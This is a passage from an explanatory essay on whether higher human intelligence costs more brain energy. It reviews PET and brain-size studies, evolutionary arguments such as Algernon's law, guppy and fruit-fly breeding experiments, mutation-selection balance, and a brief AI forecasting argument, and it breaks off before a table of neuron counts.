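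PET avoids that problem, but the usual figure is glucose per gram, so it can mislead when brains differ in size. Haier and colleagues measured cortical glucose use in nine people with mild intellectual disability of unknown cause, seven with Down syndrome and ten controls, all of whom were watching for a target digit. The first two groups used about 30% more glucose per gram than the controls, which looks like strong support for neural efficiency. But MRI scans also showed that their brains had only about 80% of the volume of control brains. Multiplying the two gives

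$$1.3 \times 0.8 \approx 1.04,$$

so their brains as a whole used about the same amount of energy as the controls'. The calculation is rough. The controls for brain size were a different set of people, with an average IQ of 126, and ten of the eleven were men, while most of the people with disabilities were women. Since men have larger brains on average, the true size gap was probably smaller, which would leave the low-scoring groups using somewhat more in total. The controls also had a blurred, harder version of the digit task. Still, a large difference per gram can shrink to almost nothing once one allows for brain size.

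Some researchers use "efficiency" in a sense that doesn't involve energy. In network theory, a network is efficient if a signal can get from any point to any other in few steps. Zakharov, Tabueva and colleagues (2020), in *Alpha Band Resting-State EEG Connectivity Is Associated With Non-verbal Intelligence*, recorded the resting EEG of 165 people and found that those with higher scores on Raven's matrices tended to have longer paths. They present this as support for neural efficiency, although longer paths make a network less efficient in this sense. The correlation also disappeared when they estimated where in the brain the signals came from. They cite a study of more than a thousand people that found no significant link between intelligence and resting activity measured with functional MRI. These results don't show how much energy anyone's brain was using.

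### Bigger brains

The evidence on brain size is much better. When researchers first compared MRI measurements of brain volume with IQ in 1991, they found a correlation of 0.51 among 20 men. Later samples were larger and usually gave lower correlations, as often happens when the first result to attract attention was inflated by chance. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24.

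Other researchers had combined some of the same data and reached estimates as high as 0.40, so Pietschnig and colleagues tested 432 reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or lower. They also found signs that selective publication had slightly inflated the estimate. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation of 0.276 for 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and selective publication of small samples can't explain that result. The true correlation is probably around 0.25.

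A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24² ≈ 0.058), so two people with the same IQ can easily have brains of very different sizes. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little or not at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate. At least one kind of difference in brain organisation therefore seems to make up for a good deal of tissue.

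Family background could produce a correlation between brain size and intelligence even if brain size doesn't affect intelligence. Children in well-off families could have both better nutrition, which helps the brain grow, and better schooling, which raises test scores. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they grow up in the same home. Early sibling comparisons had fewer than 100 people each and found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Lee, McGue and colleagues used much larger samples in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (2019). Within families, they found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with brain volume in 1,022 people and 0.19 with head circumference in 2,698 others, after correcting for measurement error.

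*Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) adds genetic evidence on whether brain size affects intelligence. All 24 of the genetic variants most clearly linked to brain volume in one analysis also shifted IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of 243 variants linked to IQ shifted brain volume in the same direction. We would expect this difference if brain size is one of many things that affect intelligence. The brain-volume variants match IQ less consistently when researchers include variants from larger studies, so Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. That would matter for energy, because two brains of the same volume could have different numbers of neurons and need different amounts of power.

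### What an IQ of 160 would add

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much more energy a very intelligent person's brain uses because of its size. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.24, the best guess for such a person's brain volume is 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 standard deviations above average. If one standard deviation of brain volume is about 9% of the average, and power rises in proportion to volume, then

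$$0.96 \times 0.09 \times 17\ \text{W} \approx 1.5\ \text{W}.$$

That is about 30 kilocalories a day, less than a third of the energy in a banana. The estimate ranges from 0.6 to 2.3 watts across the correlations that Pietschnig and colleagues obtained.

The 9% is an assumed spread among people of the same sex, and the answer is proportional to it. Assuming that power is proportional to volume probably makes the estimate slightly too high. If glucose use instead rises with brain volume to the power 0.86, as in the scaling across mammals given earlier, the answer is about 1.25 watts. The calculation also assumes that intelligent people's brains use the normal amount of energy per gram. If the neural efficiency hypothesis were right about resting brains as well as busy ones, the extra 1.5 watts could disappear or become a saving. If the abler men in Larson and colleagues' experiment were typical,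 the true difference could be more than 1.5 watts.

The riskiest assumption is that the relation stays linear up to an IQ of 160. Only about one person in 30,000 scores that high, so a representative sample the size of Pietschnig and colleagues' entire data set would include roughly one on average. Ordinary IQ tests are also poor at telling very high scorers apart. The line could flatten at the top if exceptional scores come mostly from unusual wiring, or it could get steeper.

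There is little evidence from people with high IQ scores, and the scores it covers aren't high enough to show what much higher intelligence requires. *Assessment of the corpus callosum size in male individuals* compares 113 male members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests, with 96 other men. The Mensa members' brains were longer from front to back. Their corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, was larger even relative to brain size. These findings fit both the idea that high scorers have more brain tissue and the idea that they have better connections. But Mensa requires an IQ of only about 130, and its members may not be typical of people who qualify.

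Brain size also varies a lot among people with the same IQ. If the straight line did hold, about one person in six with an IQ of 160 would have a smaller brain than the average person of the same sex. Those brains would use less energy than average unless they used more per gram.

The 1.5-watt figure comes from estimating the brain size of people who already have very high scores, so it doesn't show that 1.5 watts is enough to raise someone's IQ by 60 points. Predicting IQ from brain size gives a very different answer. A brain one standard deviation larger than average predicts an IQ only 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 points, higher. Gaining 60 points from size alone would take a brain almost 17 standard deviations larger than average, or two and a half times the normal volume. With power rising as volume to the 0.86, that brain would use about 37 watts.

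No human brain comes anywhere near the size implied by the 37-watt figure, so the figure is not a forecast. But the gap between 1.5 and 37 watts suggests that becoming more intelligent through a bigger brain would take a lot of energy, and that people with exceptional scores mostly got there by other means. This is decent evidence that organisation matters more than power within the human range, although those other means could include better hardware, such as more neurons in the same space or faster fibres.

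### Sparse dendrites or large ones

If size explains so little, the differences may lie in the tissue itself. Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, are an obvious candidate because they hold most of the synapses, and currents in the receiving neurons account for the largest share of grey matter's energy use.

Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, studied them with MRI that tracks how water moves. Water inside a thin fibre can move along it but not far across it, so the scans can estimate how much of the tissue consists of fibres and how widely those fibres fan out. Genç and colleagues take wide fanning as a sign of more branching. They scanned 259 people who had taken a test of pattern puzzles, then checked the results in 498 people from another project.

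Higher scorers had less densely packed fibres (correlations of −0.13 and −0.10 in the two samples), less fanning (−0.21 and −0.15) and larger cortices (0.20 and 0.19). The effects are small, but the main pattern appeared in both samples. All the measures together, along with age and sex, explained 14% of the differences in scores in the first sample and 8% in the second. Genç and colleagues suggest that intelligent people have sparse, well-organised circuits that process information with less activity, which is close to Haier's idea about pruning.

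In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Natalia Goriounova and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They examined living tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobes of patients with epilepsy or tumours, usually to reach a problem deeper in the brain. Patients who scored higher on IQ tests had neurons with larger, more complex dendrites, and their neurons kept producing fast spikes when they fired repeatedly. This might help because, in a computer model, neurons with large dendrites and fast spikes followed rapid changes in their inputs more precisely.

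Both findings can be true. Genç and colleagues estimated the amount of fibre in a given volume of tissue, while Goriounova and colleagues measured individual cells. Fibre density depends on both the number of cells in the volume and the size of each. If one person's neurons each had 10% more dendrite, but there were 15% fewer of them in the same volume, the density of dendrites would be about 6% lower (1.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.94), even though every neuron was larger. Dendrites that are long but run mostly in parallel would also fan out less.

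Differences in methods and samples may also explain why the findings seem to conflict. The MRI method is indirect and picks up axons as well as dendrites. Genç and colleagues averaged over the whole cortex, whereas the surgical samples came from the upper layers of one lobe, in patients whose illness might affect both their neurons and their test scores. Testing whether the findings are consistent would require scanning patients before surgery, then counting and measuring the cells in the removed tissue.

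The two findings also suggest opposite effects on energy use. A larger dendrite has more membrane to keep charged and room for more synapses, so each cell probably uses more energy. Sparser tissue probably has fewer synapses per gram, which would lower its power use per gram because each synapse uses a roughly constant amount of energy. If high scorers have slightly larger but slightly sparser brains, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Neither team measured energy use, so this remains a guess.

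### Whether energy supply limits intelligence

Another version of the energy view is that intelligence depends on how well the brain can supply its cells with energy. The psychologist David Geary has proposed that differences in *g* come partly from differences in mitochondria, the structures inside cells that make most of their ATP. Every mental task needs ATP, so people with better mitochondria should do somewhat better at all of them, which would help explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Neuroenergetics and “General Intelligence”* (Debatin, 2020) reviews some of the evidence. Monkeys with poor working memory had more malformed mitochondria than those with good working memory, and people with mutations in their mitochondrial DNA tend to have cognitive problems.

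Debatin accepts that energy matters but thinks Geary focuses too much on mitochondria, which are little use if glucose doesn't reach them. The protein GLUT1 carries glucose from the blood into the brain, and in people with a genetic shortage of it, the severity of intellectual disability is strongly related to how impaired this transport is. Cells can also make some ATP outside the mitochondria through glycolysis, which doesn't need oxygen and accounts for about 10% of the brain's glucose use in adults and up to 30% during development.

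Debatin therefore proposes measuring the most ATP that a person's brain can produce when demand is high. Different brains could reach the same maximum in different ways, just as one high jumper may clear a bar through long training and another through height. This could explain why studies of a single part of the system tend to find small effects.

The evidence from illness is weaker than it looks, as Debatin recognises in the case of mitochondria. A severe fault in one part of the system can hold back everything else, while a mild one may make no difference because other parts compensate. Clearing a blocked fuel line will make a car faster, but it doesn't follow that a wider fuel line would make a healthy car faster. Experiments with extra glucose or oxygen have had mixed results. Debatin reports that glucose seems to help more on demanding tasks and in people who regulate glucose poorly,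 as one would expect if supply is a limit for some people but not for most.

Larson and colleagues' experiment is fairly close to the test that Debatin proposes, since it pushed everyone near their own limit, and the more able men did use more glucose. But it doesn't show whether they remembered more digits because their brains could use more fuel, or used more fuel because they were remembering more digits. To find out, researchers would have to raise or lower the brain's fuel supply in healthy people and see whether their limits changed.

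Even if the theory is right, it doesn't imply that greater intelligence takes much more energy. In Geary's version, better mitochondria get more ATP from each molecule of glucose. On the estimate given earlier, only about 44% of the energy in glucose reaches ATP. A brain that raised that to 50% would have about 14% more ATP from the same food, so the theory allows for a more capable brain on the same 17 watts. In Debatin's version, intelligence depends on the brain's maximum power, which it may need only occasionally. A brain that could raise its power by 20% when necessary, instead of 10%, would use an extra 1.7 watts at its peak and might use nothing extra the rest of the time.

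### A study that could settle it

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the whole brain's energy use, in watts, in a large group that includes many people with very high scores. Some existing PET studies remove this information. In *Metabolic connectivity has greater predictive utility for age and cognition*, Deery, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked glucose in 86 adults as they watched a video, and related the results to tests of memory and mental control. They wanted to know which regions rise and fall together, so they scaled each person's signal to its own average. This suited their purpose, but it makes a brain that uses 15 watts look the same as one that uses 19.

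The sample would need to be large because people's glucose use varies so much. In the groups that Larson and colleagues and Haier and colleagues scanned, the standard deviation of glucose use per gram among people without disabilities was about 16% to 24% of the average, and some of that was measurement error. If the standard deviation is 20% and intelligence affects power only through brain size, the expected correlation between IQ and total brain power is only about 0.1. Researchers would need around 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing about 180 people who average an IQ of 145 with 180 who average 100 would give a similar chance with fewer people, but only about one person in 740 scores 145 or more.

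Radiation limits make it harder to scan the same person at rest and then again on a hard task. Each of Deery and colleagues' participants received 4.8 millisieverts, just under Australia's yearly limit of 5 for adult research volunteers, so the two scans could have to be spread over two years or use a lower dose. The researchers would also have to measure brain volume, to calculate the whole brain's glucose use, and oxygen use, because glycolysis uses glucose without using oxygen. Including siblings would help to rule out differences between families.

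If intelligence affects energy use only through brain size, each additional 15 IQ points should go with about 2% more power, or a little under 0.4 watts. A much steeper rise would be good evidence for the energy view. No rise, or a fall, would suggest that more intelligent people's brains make up for their extra size by using less energy per gram.

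## Why evolution did not make everyone a genius

If someone with an IQ of 160 typically needs only about 1.5 watts more than average, it is odd that such people are so rare. That is about 30 kilocalories a day, which seems like little extra food for a much better mind, even for a hunter-gatherer. Some writers take the rarity of genius as evidence that much higher intelligence has a hidden drawback.

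### The argument from evolution

Suppose that some simple change would make people far more intelligent, that a mutation could produce it, that more intelligent people leave more surviving children, and that the change has no other effects. Then people born with it would have more descendants than everyone else, and after enough generations the whole population would have it. Most people are not geniuses, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Anyone who is sure of the first three will conclude that the change also does harm.

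The human brain grew enormously in the recent evolutionary past, so many of its mechanisms are new. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) argues that these mechanisms haven't had time to become so dependent on one another that changing any of them breaks the others. Simple improvements to intelligence should therefore still be possible, and if a harmless one with a huge effect existed, it should already have spread. The title refers to Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a mouse's surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

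The law concerns how many descendants people have, so the drawback could be anything that reduces that number. For example, a change that made people brilliant but uninterested in having children would fit the law even if it used no extra energy. CasioTheSane's proposal that the drawback is higher energy use therefore needs separate evidence.

Yudkowsky never meant the law to be absolute, and compares it to Murphy's law, which engineers keep in mind without treating it as physics. In a 2002 mailing-list message, he worded it more softly, saying that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage. The law covers only simple changes, so a set of changes that are each harmful alone and useful only together could be an exception, because evolution would take eons to assemble such a set. The law also covers only hardware, so it doesn't rule out gains from teaching, though Yudkowsky doubted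 in 1996 that better ways of thinking could achieve much. And a change that is simple for a surgeon or a chemist may be one that no single mutation could make.

The essayist Gwern Branwen applied the same reasoning to drugs and supplements in *The Algernon Argument* (2010). Gwern expects most "smart drugs" to do little for healthy people, with exceptions such as stimulants, where we can identify what the drawback used to be. This rule is better than CasioTheSane's advice to dismiss any drug that doesn't raise brain metabolism, because it requires a plausible drawback without assuming that the drawback must be energy use.

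### When the catch no longer matters

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the argument into a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if an intervention would improve us, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

One possible explanation is that the trade-offs have changed. A trait that did more harm than good on the African savannah may be useful now, because we have resources that our ancestors lacked or face demands that they didn't. Another is that we value things that selection doesn't favour. For example, people want contraception even though it leaves them with fewer descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg also note that people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children in many modern societies, which may be another example. The last explanation is that evolution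 could not have produced the trait, perhaps because every small step towards it would have done harm, whereas people with the right tools could produce it directly. They advise caution with this one, since evolution has often done things by primitive means that engineers still can't do.

Food is their main example of a changed trade-off. It was scarce for much of human evolution, so energy spent on the brain was energy that a body could not spend on fighting infection or having children. Most people in rich countries now have more food than they need. The hypothetical brain described earlier, which gains 60 IQ points through size alone, would use about 20 watts more than a normal one:

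$$20\ \text{W} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \approx 1{,}730\ \text{kJ} \approx 410\ \text{kcal a day}.$$

A hunter-gatherer in a bad season could die for lack of 410 kilocalories, but someone with access to a supermarket can get that from less than two Mars bars. If energy was what limited intelligence, Algernon's law may explain why people's ancestors weren't more intelligent, but it is a poor reason to think that people today couldn't be.

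Because the demands on the brain have changed, some improvements could require no extra energy. Reading and algebra are too recent for much selection to have acted on them. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that a brain could become better at abstract symbols by giving up some of the cortex used for smell or navigation. This would suit a mathematician who can navigate by phone, but it would have suited almost nobody 50,000 years ago.

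A change with one known drawback may have others. Sleeping less, for example, would burn more calories, and most people could now eat enough to make up for that. But sleep also does things that biologists don't fully understand, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that a drug that replaces sleep might interfere with them.

### Breeding guppies with bigger brains

Biologists have bred small animals for intelligence to see what goes wrong, an experiment nobody can do on people. In the best-known experiment, Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues started with three separate populations of guppies, each with 75 pairs. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. From each population they founded one line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and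 another from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size.

In the learning test, described in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues hung a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food by the same number. The two large symbols covered the same total area as the four small ones, so the fish could not choose by the amount of ink. The researchers then removed the food, made all the symbols the same size, and watched which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones (*p* = 0.006).

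The biologists Sue Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this was about learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that the large-brained fish might simply have liked one of the numbers. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food, so all of them must have eaten during training. They also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no clear difference in preference (*p* = 0.192). These are good answers, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no preference. A gain on one task also isn't a gain in general intelligence. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) reports a harder test of 96 females from the seventh generation, in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size made no difference to how the fish approached it, although the lines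 had differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons by the fifth generation.

The large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. In a later experiment, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept fish from the fourth generation in separate tanks and gave them slightly more food than they could finish. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, about 18% less than the small-brained fish, which lived for 1,274.

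This complicates the conclusion about supermarkets, because the large-brained guppies had all the food they wanted and still had disadvantages. According to Kotrschal and colleagues, they ate no more than the others and digested their food no better. If their brains used more energy, that probably left less for the rest of the body. Plentiful food removes a trade-off only if the body responds by taking in more of it, and these fish seem to have kept dividing up a fixed amount of energy. Alternatively, the disadvantages may have had little to do with energy. The genes that enlarge a guppy's brain might directly affect its gut or immune system. Measuring the fish's metabolic rates would help to tell these explanations apart, but Kotrschal and colleagues hadn't done so by 2019.

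A later experiment gave a different result. Kotrschal, Kolm and other colleagues bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, instead of a larger brain overall. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* notes that these fish did better on several standard cognitive tests, and that nobody has reported smaller guts or fewer offspring. Perhaps the amount of extra tissue is too small for such losses to show. Even so, adding tissue where it is most useful seems to involve smaller trade-offs than enlarging the whole brain.

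We can't assume the guppy findings apply to people. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brain size trades off against gut size, told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

### Breeding fruit flies that learn faster

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies two kinds of fruit jelly to lay eggs on, one containing bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies again without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that hadn't contained it the first time. Flies that remembered which jelly to avoid therefore left more descendants. The populations were clearly better at learning this after about 15 generations, and the experiment ran for 51. They also improved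 at a different task that used another sense, so they hadn't just evolved a dislike of one kind of jelly.

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested whether faster learning had a drawback. Larvae from the fast-learning populations did worse than larvae from control populations when they had to compete for limited food. This disadvantage appeared before the flies were old enough to use their learning ability to choose where to lay eggs.

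Other fly experiments found the same trade-off in reverse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food over many generations. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well than others early in life, though the gap disappeared with age. It also found that flies bred for learning died younger.

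These results fit the energy view, since higher energy use would be expected to harm larvae when they are short of food. But the experimenters measured survival and competition, which reflect the brain's energy use only indirectly. A larva could lose the competition for food because its nervous system uses more energy, or because the same genes make it eat more slowly.

The drawbacks of faster learning can also be very small. *What are the costs of learning?* (2019) compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones. Under comfortable conditions, the two groups did not differ in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the fast learners slowly lost their advantage over the generations once the experimenters stopped selecting for it. Such a small drawback would be nearly impossible to detect in a laboratory but could still matter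 over thousands of generations in the wild.

### What food and birth can explain

Energy was certainly expensive for our ancestors, most of all for their children, whose brains at their peak take 43% of all the energy the body needs in a day. On the earlier estimate, a person with an IQ of 160 has a brain about 8.6% larger than average. If that holds in childhood too, the extra at the peak comes to

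$$0.086 \times 0.43 \approx 3.7\%$$

more food. That is a real burden in a famine, but a modest one for so large a difference in ability. Getting the same 60 points from size alone is another matter. A brain that uses 37 watts in an adult, instead of 17, would raise a young child's total needs by about half, at the age when the child is least able to find food.

The birth canal also limits the size of a newborn's head, and walking upright limits the size of the birth canal. A brain 8.6% larger in volume needs a head less than 3% wider in each direction, but a brain two and a half times the normal volume needs one about 36% wider, which no mother could deliver. A baby could do more of its growing after birth, but a longer childhood increases the risk of dying before having children. Caesarean sections and modern medicine have reduced both risks, so Bostrom and Sandberg count these problems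 as changed trade-offs too.

Food and birth therefore explain very well why human brains stopped getting bigger, but not why better wiring or more efficient cells failed to spread through brains of the same size. Most of the differences in intelligence between people probably come from wiring or cell efficiency, since the IQ-linked variants that Lee and Morris describe shift brain volume in the same direction as IQ only slightly more often than chance.

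### Mutations that selection hasn't removed

Part of the explanation may be that evolution never finishes cleaning up. Every child is born with a few dozen new mutations, and some of them do slight harm. Selection removes harmful mutations, but only as fast as their carriers leave fewer children, and new ones arrive all the time. The number in the population settles where the two balance. If each person gets *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the expected number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, then

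$$\text{average number carried} = \frac{U}{s}.$$

In an invented example, each person is born with one new harmful mutation (*U* = 1), and each mutation reduces fitness by 1% (*s* = 0.01). The average person then carries 100 of these mutations, with a standard deviation of 10. If each one lowers IQ by one point, they alone give IQ a standard deviation of 10 points. Selection always favours higher intelligence in this example, and intelligence has no hidden drawback. Yet average IQ never rises, because new mutations cancel the one point that selection adds each generation.

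Algernon's law doesn't apply to this case, because removing 100 mutations at once isn't a simple change. A person with unusually few of them would be more intelligent without needing more energy, and might well need less.

The idea predicts that rare variants matter, because selection keeps a harmful mutation rare if the harm is more than slight. *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality* (David Hill, Ruben Arslan and colleagues, 2018) used data from about 20,000 people from Scottish families. Relatives share rare variants as well as common ones, so comparing them picks up effects that standard surveys of common variants miss. Genes accounted for about half of the differences in intelligence, and more than half of that genetic contribution came from variants that the standard surveys capture poorly. Hill and colleagues regard this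 as consistent with a balance between mutation and selection.

Whole-genome sequencing gives a smaller estimate of the share of heritability due to rare variants. Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank to study 34 traits and diseases. On average, common variants explained 68% of the heritability estimated from family comparisons, and rare variants explained 20%. This average may not hold for intelligence. But if rare variants account for between a quarter and a little over half of the genetic part, and genes account for half of all the differences in IQ, then rare variants explain roughly an eighth to a quarter of those differences, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation to other causes.

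*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation associated with extremely high intelligence* (Sarah Spain, Inti Pedroso and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,409 people with intelligence scores in about the top three in 10,000 with 3,253 people from the general population. It found no single protein-altering variant that reliably went with very high intelligence. Among the rare variants with the strongest hints of an effect, fewer than expected were more common in the high scorers, as we would expect if such variants usually do harm. This is weak evidence, because the study's chip covered only a selection of the rare variants that exist.

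Older fathers pass on more new mutations, but this should lower their children's intelligence only slightly, because most of the harmful mutations that a person carries are old ones. In the example above, a father who passed on 50% more new mutations would lower his child's score by about half a point, out of the 100 that the average person is missing. That is hard to separate from the effects of birth order and of growing up a few years later. Studies of Swedish men have found that having an older father has no such effect on intelligence, but this is not strong evidence that mutations don't matter. Older fathers do have more children with certain psychiatric disorders.

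Each common variant shifts IQ by well under a point, so selection on any one of them is weak. Some may be old mutations that persist because they are barely harmful. Others may persist because they help in one way and hurt in another.

### Trade-offs within the mind

Improving a mental ability may also have mental drawbacks. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011), in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, argue that more of an ability isn't always better, for two reasons. First, many abilities work best at a moderate level. Someone who can't stop concentrating, for example, misses what is going on around them. Drugs that sharpen attention often help people whose attention is poor, but do nothing for people whose attention is already good, or make it worse. Second, improving one ability can damage another, as when an extraordinary memory for detail makes it harder to see a general pattern. Yudkowsky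 expected a similar trade-off from enlarging one part of the mind at its neighbours' expense: "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less."

This explanation is persuasive for particular talents but seems a poor one for differences in general intelligence. If strength in one ability mostly meant weakness in another, scores on different mental tests should often be negatively correlated, but they are usually positively correlated.

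The trade-offs could still exist, though, hidden by differences in people's general condition. Families with big houses also tend to have expensive cars, although any one family that spends more on its house has less left for a car. Incomes differ so much that comparing families hides the trade-off. In the same way, people with fewer harmful mutations could be better at everything, while each person's brain still had to balance focus against flexibility. The same reasoning answers a common objection to Algernon's law, that intelligence can't have a drawback because intelligent people also tend to be healthier and more successful. General good condition could produce all of those correlations and hide a drawback, including higher energy use.

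So trade-offs within the mind may well limit how far selection can raise any one ability. They don't seem to explain why one person is generally cleverer than another, and they would limit a brain that used 40 watts just as much as one that used 17.

### Whether there was enough time

The guppies are a problem for the idea that higher intelligence is a net benefit that evolution hasn't yet had time to produce. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* (2015) points out that all three populations responded to selection on brain size within a few generations. New mutations could hardly have arisen so fast, so the variants for larger and smaller brains must already have been present.

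People have plenty of such variation as well. Breeders predict the response to selection with a simple equation,

$$R = h^2 S,$$

where *S* is how far the parents are above the average of their generation, *h*² is the share of the differences that children inherit, and *R* is how far the children's average rises. If slightly larger families among clever people put the average parent one IQ point above the rest, and *h*² is 0.5, each generation gains half a point. A gain of 60 points would take 120 generations, or about 3,000 years. The equation is only reliable over a few generations, and the variation might run short along the way. But humans have existed for something like a hundred times as long, so a lack of time can't be the main explanation unless the advantage of being clever was usually tiny. New mutations can absorb a steady gain, as in the invented example, and so can an opposing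 cost.

Ancient DNA suggests that there was some evolution towards higher intelligence. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (Akbari, Barton et al., 2024) compared the DNA of more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years with that of people living there now. Variants associated today with higher intelligence scores and more schooling had become more common than chance would explain. Ancient people left no test scores, however, and Akbari and colleagues caution that selection may have favoured those variants for some other effect. If selection did act on intelligence, the benefits of being slightly cleverer outweighed the drawbacks in these populations, and limited time is part of the reason they did not become cleverer still.

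Time matters more when a change requires more than reshuffling existing variants. An entirely different way of wiring a cortex might need many coordinated mutations, each useless or harmful without the others. Selection could take hundreds of millions of years to produce it, or never produce it, even if it used less power than the present wiring. Bostrom and Sandberg's third answer applies to this case, but neither guppy studies nor genetic surveys can show how many such designs exist.

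### Why a genius isn't easy to design

If people differ mainly through faults and small variants, greater intelligence may seem close at hand. The brains of the least and most able people are almost identical in design, so, the argument goes, the step between them must be small and another step of the same size should be easy. Some people have made this argument about AI, predicting that a system reaching the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost at once.

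Katja Grace, a researcher who runs the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, thinks this is a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have a broken part, perhaps a fuel tank, which can be fixed in an afternoon. Turning the first crawling car into a rocket car took engineers about two centuries, so someone whose first car has just begun to crawl can't infer from the yard that it will soon race. The most intelligent people may likewise be better copies of the same design as everyone else, in which case the gap between people is almost no evidence of how hard it is to improve the design.

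Grace uses dead people to make the same point, that two brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes one of them work. A dead brain closely resembles a living one, and AI surpassed dead brains long ago, but nobody concluded that it was about to surpass living ones. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. That is true, but it supports Grace's point, because the missing activity is a difference of this kind.

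The genetic evidence partly supports Grace. Rare variants that damage proteins mostly lower ability. But common variants account for a good deal of the variation, and many of them appear to make small adjustments rather than cause damage. Grace acknowledged that the conclusion would depend on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. Even if all of it did, the human design would allow for more ability than the best human has. In the invented example, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations, and the luckiest person in 30,000 would still carry about 60. Removing those 60 would take someone well past the human range without any new design, provided the effects kept adding up. Nobody has tested whether they do this far from the average.

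The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, so engineers would not normally have an excellent design and only broken examples of it. Her argument removes one reason to expect fast progress, but AI could still improve quickly for other reasons.

If John von Neumann had an ordinary human brain with unusually few faults and a lucky set of common variants, that would explain how so much ability could fit into a normal energy budget. Correcting a fault needn't increase the brain's power use, and a neuron that leaks fewer ions needs less power. But von Neumann would then be evidence of how well the human design can work with few faults. A mind far beyond that might need a different design, and we couldn't infer its energy use from any human example.

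## What animals with small or cheap brains show

Comparing species can partly show how much energy a different brain design would need. Crows and parrots do some things about as well as apes, with brains that weigh a twentieth as much or less. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but elephants don't seem to do three times as much thinking.

### Why brain mass misleads

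A cow's brain is well over 100 times as heavy as a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. One reason is that the cow's brain has more skin, muscle and retina to deal with. Among mammals, brain mass rises roughly as body mass to the power ¾, so a muskrat, which is 16 times as heavy as a mouse, has a brain about eight times as heavy. The encephalization quotient corrects for this by dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass this rule predicts for its body size. It is 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen.

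The encephalization quotient matches intelligence less well when more species are compared. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than great apes, although great apes think more flexibly, and that an African elephant's quotient of 1.3 is similar to a squirrel's.

Counting neurons works better. In the method that produced most of the figures below, researchers grind up brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, floating evenly in the liquid. They count the nuclei in a few drops, use an antibody to find out what fraction came from neurons, and multiply up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give these results for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of the work in reasoning:

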